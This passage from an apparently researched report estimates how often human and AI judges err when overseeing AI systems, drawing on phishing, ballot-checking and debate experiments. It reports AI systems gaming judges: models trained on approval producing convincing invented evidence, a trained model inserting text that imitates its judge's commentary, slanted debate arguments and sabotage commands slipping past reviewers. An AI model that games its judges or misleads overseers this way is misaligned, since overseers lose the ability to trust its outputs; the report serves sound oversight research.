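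Experiments give weaker grounds for confidence. Rahman and colleagues summarise one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as the work of a human or an AI system had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. In a smaller study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. They were repairing the code as well as judging it, which may have required them to understand more of it.

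Extra time is also an unreliable sign of a better check. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages, but the distances their eyes jumped between points, a measure of thoroughness in the study, stayed about the same. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the reviewers found, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time improved detection.

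The first step can fail for code too. Repository studies that Rahman and colleagues cite found that many pull requests from AI agents received no human review, and that people often guided the agents without independently inspecting the agents' code. If reviewers caught 80% of the flaws in the code they reviewed, but reviewed only half of the pull requests, they would catch 40% of flaws overall. Developers' confidence in their AI-assisted code can't substitute for review. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people who didn't, but were more confident that it was secure.

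Reviewers also may not take the last step, which is to act on a doubt. When something remained unclear at the end of a review, 43.9% of the survey's respondents said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Even by their own account, then, fewer than half would block the AI-written change. Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause the review of AI-written code than of human-written code. A reviewer can ask a colleague about the colleague's own code, but a person who submits an agent's code may not understand it.

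### Choosing a rate

An analyst can choose a miss rate by asking which of the four steps the design ensures. If everyone has to make the comparison, has a reliable record of the right answer and takes enough time, the best experiments support a miss rate between 1% and 10%, with the higher figures for confusing formats and deliberate near matches. If people can skip the check and have no such record, the Ann Arbor voters' miss rate of 93% is a more realistic starting point. For code, it is safer to measure how many known flaws reviewers find in similar programs than to use either figure. These rates come from short studies of volunteers, online workers or developers, and may not apply to trained judges whose job is to evaluate AI systems.

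The table shows the share of people who started each check and the share of those who caught the error. For the Ann Arbor ballots, catching the error means telling a poll worker.

| Check | Study | Started | Caught it, of those who started | Caught it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fingerprints, formats from hexadecimal to sentences | Dechand and colleagues | All, as required | 90% to 97% of attacks | Not measured in normal use |
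| Compare fingerprints, worst and best configurations | Tan and colleagues | All, as required | 28% to 94% | Not measured in normal use |
| Verify a key in a messaging app | Vaziripour and colleagues | 14% completed the check; 79% after an explanation | Not measured | Not measured |
| Read a ballot, no reminder or list | Bernhard and colleagues | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| Read a ballot after hearing that it is the official record | Bernhard and colleagues | 92% | 17% | 16% |
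| Read a ballot with a list and a question from a poll worker | Bernhard and colleagues | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Read a ballot with a list, with or without reminders | Kortum and colleagues, 2020 | 23% | 76% | 18% |
| Search a ballot for changes, with a list | Kortum and colleagues, 2022 | All, as required | About 99% of changes | Not measured in normal use |
| Search a web application for seven vulnerabilities | Edmundson and colleagues | All, as hired | None of 30 developers found all seven | Not measured in normal use |

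## Estimating resistance to manipulation: phishing and slanted arguments

The voters and programmers in these experiments had errors to find, but nobody was trying to persuade them to overlook those errors. An AI system that gains from a favourable verdict might try to do so. To measure how well people resist, researchers need material written to mislead. The largest supply is phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender to get people to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff and count who falls for them. Every such email is fake, so the share of recipients who fall for it is a miss rate. This rate understates how easily people are fooled, because people who never opened the message count as having resisted it.

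### Does training help?

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight fake emails, such as requests to check a password or notes about a parcel, at random times during ordinary work. Recipients clicked on 5.7% of the emails and did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, on 4.1%. These per-email rates understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Over the whole trial, 32% of employees clicked at least once and 25% did something dangerous at least once.

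A randomly chosen half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for a phishing email. The page explained which clues they had missed and offered an optional video and quizzes, though nobody had to read any of it. The group with training did worse, with 3,593 clicks (about 6.1% of emails) against 3,087 (about 5.2%) in the group without it. One explanation Lain and colleagues consider is that the page gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

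A warning above the email worked far better. In three groups of about equal size, employees clicked 3,964 times with no warning, 1,427 times when a short banner told them the email looked suspicious, and 1,289 times when the banner also listed the reasons. The difference between the two banners was not statistically significant. However, the company attached these warnings to emails it knew were fake. A real filter would also raise false alarms, which could weaken the effect.

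Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested whether better training would do more in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Their trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. A control group saw only an error page after clicking. Four other groups received either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them. Across these four groups, training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

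More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later, but people who finish an exercise may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a static page showed no such benefit. The training also missed most staff each month, because only those who had just clicked received it. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, up from 10% after the first.

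The choice of email mattered much more than the training. A request to update an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while a supposed change to the vacation policy got 30.8%. Training reduced clicks on a weak email about a login account from 3.4% to about 1.1%, but it had almost no effect on the vacation email. The control group clicked on that email 31.0% of the time, and the four trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%.

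The average failure rate across all the phishing emails the hospital sent was about 13%. An attacker who knew which email worked best would send only that one and more than double the rate. Training AI systems to win verdicts would similarly select for the manipulation that works best, so a trial that tests judges only against typical attempts will overestimate their resistance.

These trials are strong evidence against short, optional training given to people while they are trying to do something else. They are weaker evidence about professional debate judges, who could practise for days and learn after each verdict whether they had been right. But a developer who relies on training judges this way should have to show that it works against the most effective material available. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Ho and colleagues recommend focusing on technical measures, such as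 password managers that work only on the correct site and so withhold the password even when an email has fooled the user.

### One persuasive voice

Unlike a phishing email, an AI system can answer questions and adapt to doubts, and recent ones change minds more effectively than people who are unusually good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with such people in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

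Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points. Competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international contests, raised it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research on the issues. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the debaters' gap but did not close it. In another experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI systems, rather than professional fundraisers, tried to persuade them.

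People can reasonably change their minds about policy, so these shifts are not error rates. Participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false, which is more worrying for a human judge. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

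When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline doesn't help a judge, who gives the verdict straight away, while the effect is strongest, though it might reassure someone worried about elections.

The same experiments offer some support for keeping debaters' statements short, a defence that Irving and colleagues proposed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the human debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems lost only about 30% of their effect, which left them level with the coached debaters, the best-prepared people in the study. A limit on length also gives an honest debater less room to explain.

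Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how far persuasion causes mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person with a cash incentive or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

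| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for falsehoods, people's error rate rose from about 30% to 45%. Its lies lowered their accuracy by 15.1 points and its honest arguments raised it by 12.2, but this doesn't show that lies are more persuasive, because accuracy that starts at 70% has more room to fall than to rise. The average of the two conditions was 68.8%, slightly below the accuracy of people who worked alone. Hearing one skilled advocate, without knowing whether the advocate was right, therefore didn't help on average. Carro and colleagues similarly found that consultancy did not improve human judges' accuracy, whereas debate did.

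The quiz takers did learn, since their compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its true ones did not fall significantly. But about half of Claude's arguments here were for wrong answers, and people sometimes knew enough to tell that an answer was wrong. An AI system that misled its judge rarely, and only on questions beyond the judge's knowledge, would give the judge much less to learn from. Newer models may also be more persuasive than this one.

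### Slanting one side of a debate

None of these people heard the opposing case, whereas a debate judge hears both sides and knows that at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Liu and colleagues (a different Liu), whose study of cognitive biases came up earlier, tested whether slanted presentation still sways such a judge.

The researchers built debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original puzzle had blamed. Each debater gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment: giving too much weight to early information, mistaking length for quality, being impressed by technical language, and overlooking faulty logic. Each of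 the 369 participants judged one debate, either original or slanted, and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

The slanted side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so a preference for correct answers could not be mistaken for a preference for slanted arguments. The opening accounts and everything the other side said were identical in every version of a story. Debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. Participants heard nothing about bias until they had given their verdicts.

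Slanting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a case that would otherwise have won half of its debates won about 59% of them. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant by itself, which is unsurprising because only about 80 people judged debates with any one technique. The results are therefore evidence that slanting worked overall, but not that every technique works or that any one works best. The largest estimate was for extra length, but the longer versions also contained an additional supporting reason, so some of that effect may have been a fair response to a fuller case.

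The 8.6-point figure covers only slanted debates that had already worked on AI judges. Liu and colleagues tried each debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. A typical slanted debate would probably have a smaller effect. But training would also select for whatever wins, using the actual judge's verdicts over many more rounds, so 8.6 points may be too low an estimate for a trained debater. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers told the debaters which techniques to use and did not test whether training would produce them.

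The other limit is that the researchers slanted one side's turns but left the opponent's turns unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering the original argument, which the judge never saw, and had no chance to object to the slanted one.

Judges' accuracy differed even more by speaking order. When the truthful side spoke first, 63% of judges were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second. Order may not be the cause, because the truthful side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier to solve. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used questions of opinion, found an advantage for the second speaker. Debate can avoid the problem if both sides write their statements at the same time, as Irving and colleagues suggested and Carro and colleagues did.

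### Whether an opponent can protect the judge

Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to expose manipulation and on the judge to punish it. This works only if the debaters are about equally capable, since a much stronger debater could mislead the judge in ways the weaker one cannot refute. Developers can match the debaters' abilities by having the same model play both sides. They could also let each debater see the other's internal computations, which Irving and colleagues say would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute".

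That qualification matters because the opponent has to convince the judge as well as spot the trick. The detective experiment tested neither step, but it is evidence against a weaker claim that people sometimes make for debate, that a competent case for the other side is enough to cancel a slanted one. Slanting still worked in the experiment even though the judge had a competent opposing case.

One result from the experiment is encouraging for defenders of debate. After choosing a winner, participants said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. The 88 who correctly identified the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. The expected figure without any slant is 50%, so the people who noticed the slant may have escaped its influence entirely. If an opponent's objection could make everyone notice, the slanted side's 8.6-point advantage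 might disappear. But someone who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Only 30% of those who saw a slanted debate identified the right side, so most judges would need an opponent to point out the slant.

The phishing trials support the same conclusion. A warning at the moment of decision cut clicks by about two thirds, while general training in what to look for achieved little or nothing. An opponent's objection to a particular sentence is more like the warning than the training. But the warning came from an employer with no reason to deceive, whereas an objection in a debate comes from a rival who benefits if the judge believes it. A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of manipulation. The judge must then decide which accusation is true, and may be no better at that than at the original question.

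Honest debaters may have some natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models were more persuasive when arguing for positions that matched their prior beliefs. But the same models tended to favor positions the judge already held. In direct comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs also tended to get higher quality ratings. A judge who decides by the quality of the arguments could therefore favor the less sincere debater.

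Experiments that train debaters have so far relied mostly on AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a debater with no opponent learned to game the judge. Adding a rebuttal helped the weakened judge, but its verdicts still became less reliable during training, about as fast as those of a standard judge given only a statement and a reply. Carro and colleagues describe a similar result by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. An opponent can therefore improve training on average without removing the incentive to manipulate the judge.

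Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate might appear safe only because both debaters have stayed honest so far, in which case nobody has seen whether an opponent could stop a sudden, determined attempt to manipulate the judge. An experiment with people could test this. The opponent would read the slanted argument and respond to it, and in some debates would falsely accuse an honest debater. The opponent protects judges if they turn against the debater making the slanted argument and stay with the one who is falsely accused.

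Until someone has run that experiment, it is safer to assume that the opponent does not reduce the effect of manipulation, and to add that effect to the judge's ordinary error rate. Suppose a judge is wrong in 20% of debates without slanting. If slanting by the wrong side changes the odds of a verdict as much as it did in the detective debates, the error rate rises to about 26%, or to nearly a third at the upper end of the interval. For a judge who hears only one side, the quiz gives a higher starting error rate of 45% when the AI system argues for the wrong answer, compared with 30% for people working alone on the same questions.

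## Estimating competence: people judging AI answers and debates

The 20% error rate in that example is only an illustration. Measured error rates for people judging AI answers or debates range from 16% to 70%, depending on the task. To measure these rates, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't, because testing judges who already know the answer doesn't show how well people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Some researchers have hidden a source from the judges, and others have chosen subjects that few people know about.

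### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, two debaters who could read a whole science-fiction story argued for opposite answers to a difficult question about it. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only the arguments and quotations, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. In the consultancy sessions, one person argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time.

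The participants were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its undergraduate debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilled speakers should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human speakers, the two methods did equally well.

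*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) kept the hidden text but used AI debaters throughout. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But according to Recchia and colleagues, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

The hidden text gives debaters an advantage they would often lack in practice. A liar can't forge a marked quotation, so an honest debater who finds the right passage can settle the dispute. Part of debate's success in these experiments may therefore come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge to reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the benefit shrinks when the judge can also read the text. The setup is a fair model of some real tasks, such as checking claims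 about a log of an AI agent's actions that is too long for anyone to read, but a poor model of judging a research plan, because no quotation would decide the matter.

The New York judges also had unusually good conditions for learning. The sessions ran for about seven months, and the judges saw the right answer after each one.

### Debates about unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, instead of hiding anything. Participants picked which of two statements they believed, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and picked again. On supersonic aircraft, for example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for research into such flights and gave up because they were not viable. The study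 had 507 participants, but only 92 of them judged a debate alone and then answered again on the same point. Another 80 questioned a consultant.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true starting belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false starting belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

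The starting belief was about the general subject, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to start with a false belief, to see both whether debate corrected mistakes and whether it caused them. The natural split was usually close to half, and where it wasn't, they dropped surplus responses at random.

This design explains why the judges began below the 50% that guessing would give. Each false statement fitted the corresponding false belief, so people who held that belief usually chose it. It also means that the 16-point gain belongs to this particular mix of judges. If only one judge in ten had started with a false belief, and each group had performed as it did here, accuracy would have risen from about 58% to 68%. The gain would have been smaller but the final accuracy higher. Judges who started with a false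 belief improved most, yet after the debate they were still wrong more often than right. (The change within each group was not statistically significant on its own, so the split is only a rough guide.)

Someone who starts at 20% could also improve just by answering more randomly the second time. The results from consultancy count against this explanation, because judges who held a false belief did not improve there. Across all judges, 19 in debate switched from wrong to right and 4 switched from right to wrong. In consultancy the numbers were 16 and 18. These changes of mind are better evidence for debate than the gap in final accuracy, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

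Consultancy did raise people's average confidence, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. So when judges have heard only one side, their sense of having understood the matter is weak evidence that they have. Confidence was somewhat more informative after a debate. People who read debates, either alone or before a group discussion, were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was 85 or more, but only 28% of their verdicts came with that much confidence.

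The human judges' highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from combining verdicts. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and gave more weight to the votes of confident members. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, a difference of only two groups. In groups that discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, accuracy stayed at about 62% while confidence rose.

These figures come from debates in which nobody had trained the debaters to win. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without asking experts to check them.

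### When the AI system is usually right

The consultants in these experiments defended the wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, a person decides whether to accept an answer the AI system chose, and that answer is usually right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this person is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. Researchers call the arrangement open consultancy when the system chooses which answer to defend. Open consultancy is a harder test for any oversight method, because a person who accepts every answer will already be right most of the time.

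Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew the AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its own answer, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after questioning the system. They would have got 75% by accepting its answer every time.

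Overall accuracy doesn't show how often these judges caught the system's errors. The recorded answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up right in 72 of them, so their false acceptance rate was 62.5%. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 100 of the system's right answers, or about 18%. Such a judge is still better than no judge where accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

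However, the judge contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the system gave the right answer during the conversation, contrary to the answer on record. Participants caught the system in a contradiction or worked out the answer from several replies in only 40 of the 192 cases, about a fifth. A more capable system would contradict itself less often.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They were no more accurate overall than the other participants, but they were more accurate when the system was wrong.

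The second experiment was designed to help judges do well. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. The AI system's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Ten people who searched without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

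The freelancers were more confident in the AI system's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Paying later recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A freelancer who confirmed one minor claim in an answer may have become more confident in its conclusion. Misleading search results could have had a similar effect, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because only ten people searched unaided.

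In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that many participants had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the system doesn't. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They add that their own null results come from simple methods and are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general.

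Judges might learn from experience when to distrust a system, but only if somebody tells them when they were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. With feedback after each question, people followed the adviser 67% of the time when it had always been right and 21% of the time when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. This is a serious problem for oversight, because developers need human judges most on questions where nobody can supply feedback.

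### Answers trained for approval

A judge's error rate may also rise as a system learns what the judge approves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of training on human ratings. The researchers hired 35 freelancers to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students of computing or electronics to judge short programs. The raters saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

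Training raised the approval rate but barely changed how often the outputs were right. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

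On the reading questions, raters judged the trained model's wrong answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't taking less care. But the time limits were severe. The passages would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so raters had to rely heavily on the argument that came with each answer. After training, those arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions.

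Raters misjudged the programs for a different reason. They typically wrote and ran a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass them all, so a rater could carry out this check perfectly and still accept a faulty program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore separates the rate at which a check passes a false claim from the rate at which the person carries out the check incorrectly. More careful raters would lower only the second rate.

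The cause of the increase is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

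Their criticism concerns how the misleading outputs came about, but the raters' mistakes were real either way. The "after" figures are therefore best read as showing how often hired raters can be wrong once a system has learned to exploit a flawed reward, not as a forecast of what ordinary training does. The "before" figures don't depend on that training, and even there raters accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs.

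### When an opponent helps an AI judge

Debate helps AI judges less consistently than it helped the people in Carro and colleagues' study. In that study, reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could help them less.

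*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation of when debate works. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had the critic's response.

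Where debate helped, it cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections almost unchanged. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The explanation is only a hypothesis because it is based on five pairings, but developers could test both conditions before relying on a judge.

These were judgments of finished answers, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examines a model as it trains against an AI judge. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, and RLAIF is training on ratings from an AI model. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

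Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that imitated the judge's own commentary. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

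Accuracy held up after the two-point gain, which matters more than the gain itself. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when a model's accuracy had peaked, so developers would not know when to stop.

Debate achieved this only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, because the judge mistook length for quality. The researchers think that debate training will normally lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, although it could learn to recognise wrong answers itself. A weak judge can therefore limit what a well-informed and honest critic achieves.

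The result is encouraging for debate, but mathematics is a favourable test because errors are relatively clear-cut. The judge was also a model closely related to the one it judged. A person supervising a much more capable system might fail in ways this experiment could not reveal.

### Do security's figures apply to hired judges?

Most security experiments studied people who were neither trained nor paid for the task and were trying to do something else at the time. A developer could fairly object that a professional judge has none of these handicaps, and the ballot experiments support the objection. Ordinary voters in Ann Arbor failed to report 93% of the altered ballots, while people in Houston whose only task was to search for changes, and who had a list to compare against, missed about 1% of them.

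Yet hired people also miss a great deal. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study were paid and had time and internet access, but did no better than blind acceptance. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a reading question as for a wrong one, but still accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers before training. None of the 30 developers hired to examine a web application found all seven of its vulnerabilities. Newly trained airport screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Hired people may not even do the work themselves. At least one of the 106 freelancers passed the job to someone else, as the rules allowed.

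An AI system may also be a stronger opponent than a fraudster. A phisher who emails thousands of people learns little more than who clicked, whereas an AI system in training can receive thousands of verdicts and adjust to each. The success rate of ordinary fraud therefore probably understates the threat.

How far security's figures carry over depends on which part of the judge's performance they measure.

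The attention findings on how many people never start a check mostly do not apply to someone whose job is to perform it, but they do apply to programmers who approve their own assistants' commands, because they are busy with other work, like web users. Repetition and rarity affect both groups. A hired reviewer who reads hundreds of sound answers for each bad one faces much the same problem as a baggage screener, so the rise in misses from 7% to 30% in the baggage experiment is a better warning than the voters' 93%. Rarity is less of a problem in debates between two conflicting answers, since at least one side is always wrong.

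Click rates from phishing trials can't be used to estimate how often a judge would be manipulated, because they depend on how busy the staff were, how many opened the email and what it promised. The trials also found that the best attack works far better than the average one and that brief training offers little protection, and both findings should apply to judges. Results from experiments with AI persuaders, such as the 8.6-point shift from slanted arguments, are better for estimating rates because those experiments are closer to the judge's situation.

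Security's record is least useful for estimating a judge's competence. The low error rates for comparing keys apply only if the judge has the right answer to compare with, and a judge of advanced AI usually doesn't. Experiments in which people judge AI answers and debates are a better source.

| What people judged | Error rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about a hidden story | 16% of verdicts | Practised judges, feedback, genuine quotations |
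| Short debate about unfamiliar facts | 42% of verdicts | About half began with a false belief |
| Answer from a system that is right 75% of the time | About 62% of wrong answers accepted | Judges could question the system |
| Short program | 30% of wrong programs accepted; 48% after training for approval | Ten minutes, with the chance to run tests |
| Answer about a long passage | 41% to 47% of wrong answers accepted; 65% to 70% after training for approval | Three minutes |

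It is reasonable to start by assuming that a hired judge who reviews single AI answers outside their own expertise has a false acceptance rate of 30% to 70%. The upper half of that range applies to systems trained on the approval of similar people. For debates, the evidence supports an error rate between about 15% and 40%. The lower figure requires practised judges and evidence a liar can't forge.

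None of these rates is close to an error bound of 1% or 2%. The researchers chose difficult questions, and judges would do better on an ordinary mix. But a developer who wants to assume a much lower rate has to measure it on the induced distribution, the questions that the trained system produces.

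## Calculating what the errors do to the guarantee

A judge who is wrong 2% of the time may be good enough for one design and useless for another, because designs differ in how many judgments they need and how much damage one mistake does. An analyst therefore has to calculate how the error rate for a single judgment affects the whole design's guarantee. Figures below without a named source are worked examples, not measurements.

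### Chains

Some guarantees require every judgment in a series to be correct. In amplification, for example, one bad answer to a subquestion can spoil the result. If each of n judgments is independently wrong with probability e, the chance that all are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. In a chain of 20 judgments, all are right 67% of the time when e is 2%, but only 12% when e is 10%. For all 20 to be right 95% of the time, the judge could make only about one mistake in 390 judgments.

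The conclusion may survive some mistakes, so these figures are a lower bound on its accuracy. The same number of mistakes can also spoil far fewer chains if the mistakes cluster. If the 2% comes entirely from sessions in which the judge is too tired to get anything right, 98% of chains are wholly right.

When a reviewer must approve an AI agent's commands, an agent that attempts sabotage may need the reviewer to make only one mistake. If the reviewer misses half of all dangerous commands and the agent proposes three, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. With a miss rate of 10%, it is still 27%.

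### Juries

Combining several verdicts can reduce errors. The classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from the late 18th century. As Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, explain, if judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. Five independent judges who are each wrong on 20% of questions give a wrong majority with this probability:

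10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8%

If each judge is wrong more than half the time, however, adding judges makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Some of the hired raters described earlier accepted 65% of the wrong answers from a system trained for approval. A majority of five such raters, voting independently, would accept 76% of them. At the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, a majority of five would approve 98% of dangerous commands. Majority voting therefore helps against harmful cases only if each judge catches more than half of them, no matter how accurate the judges are overall.

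A simple majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, five judges are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority is right 82% of the time, so following the best judge alone would be better, provided someone knows who that is.

All these figures assume independent mistakes. Suppose five judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on a tenth of questions. If each is still wrong on 20% of all questions, each errs on about 11% of the rest. The majority is then wrong 11.0% of the time, nearly twice the rate for independent mistakes, and adding more judges with the same misconception could not bring that below 10%.

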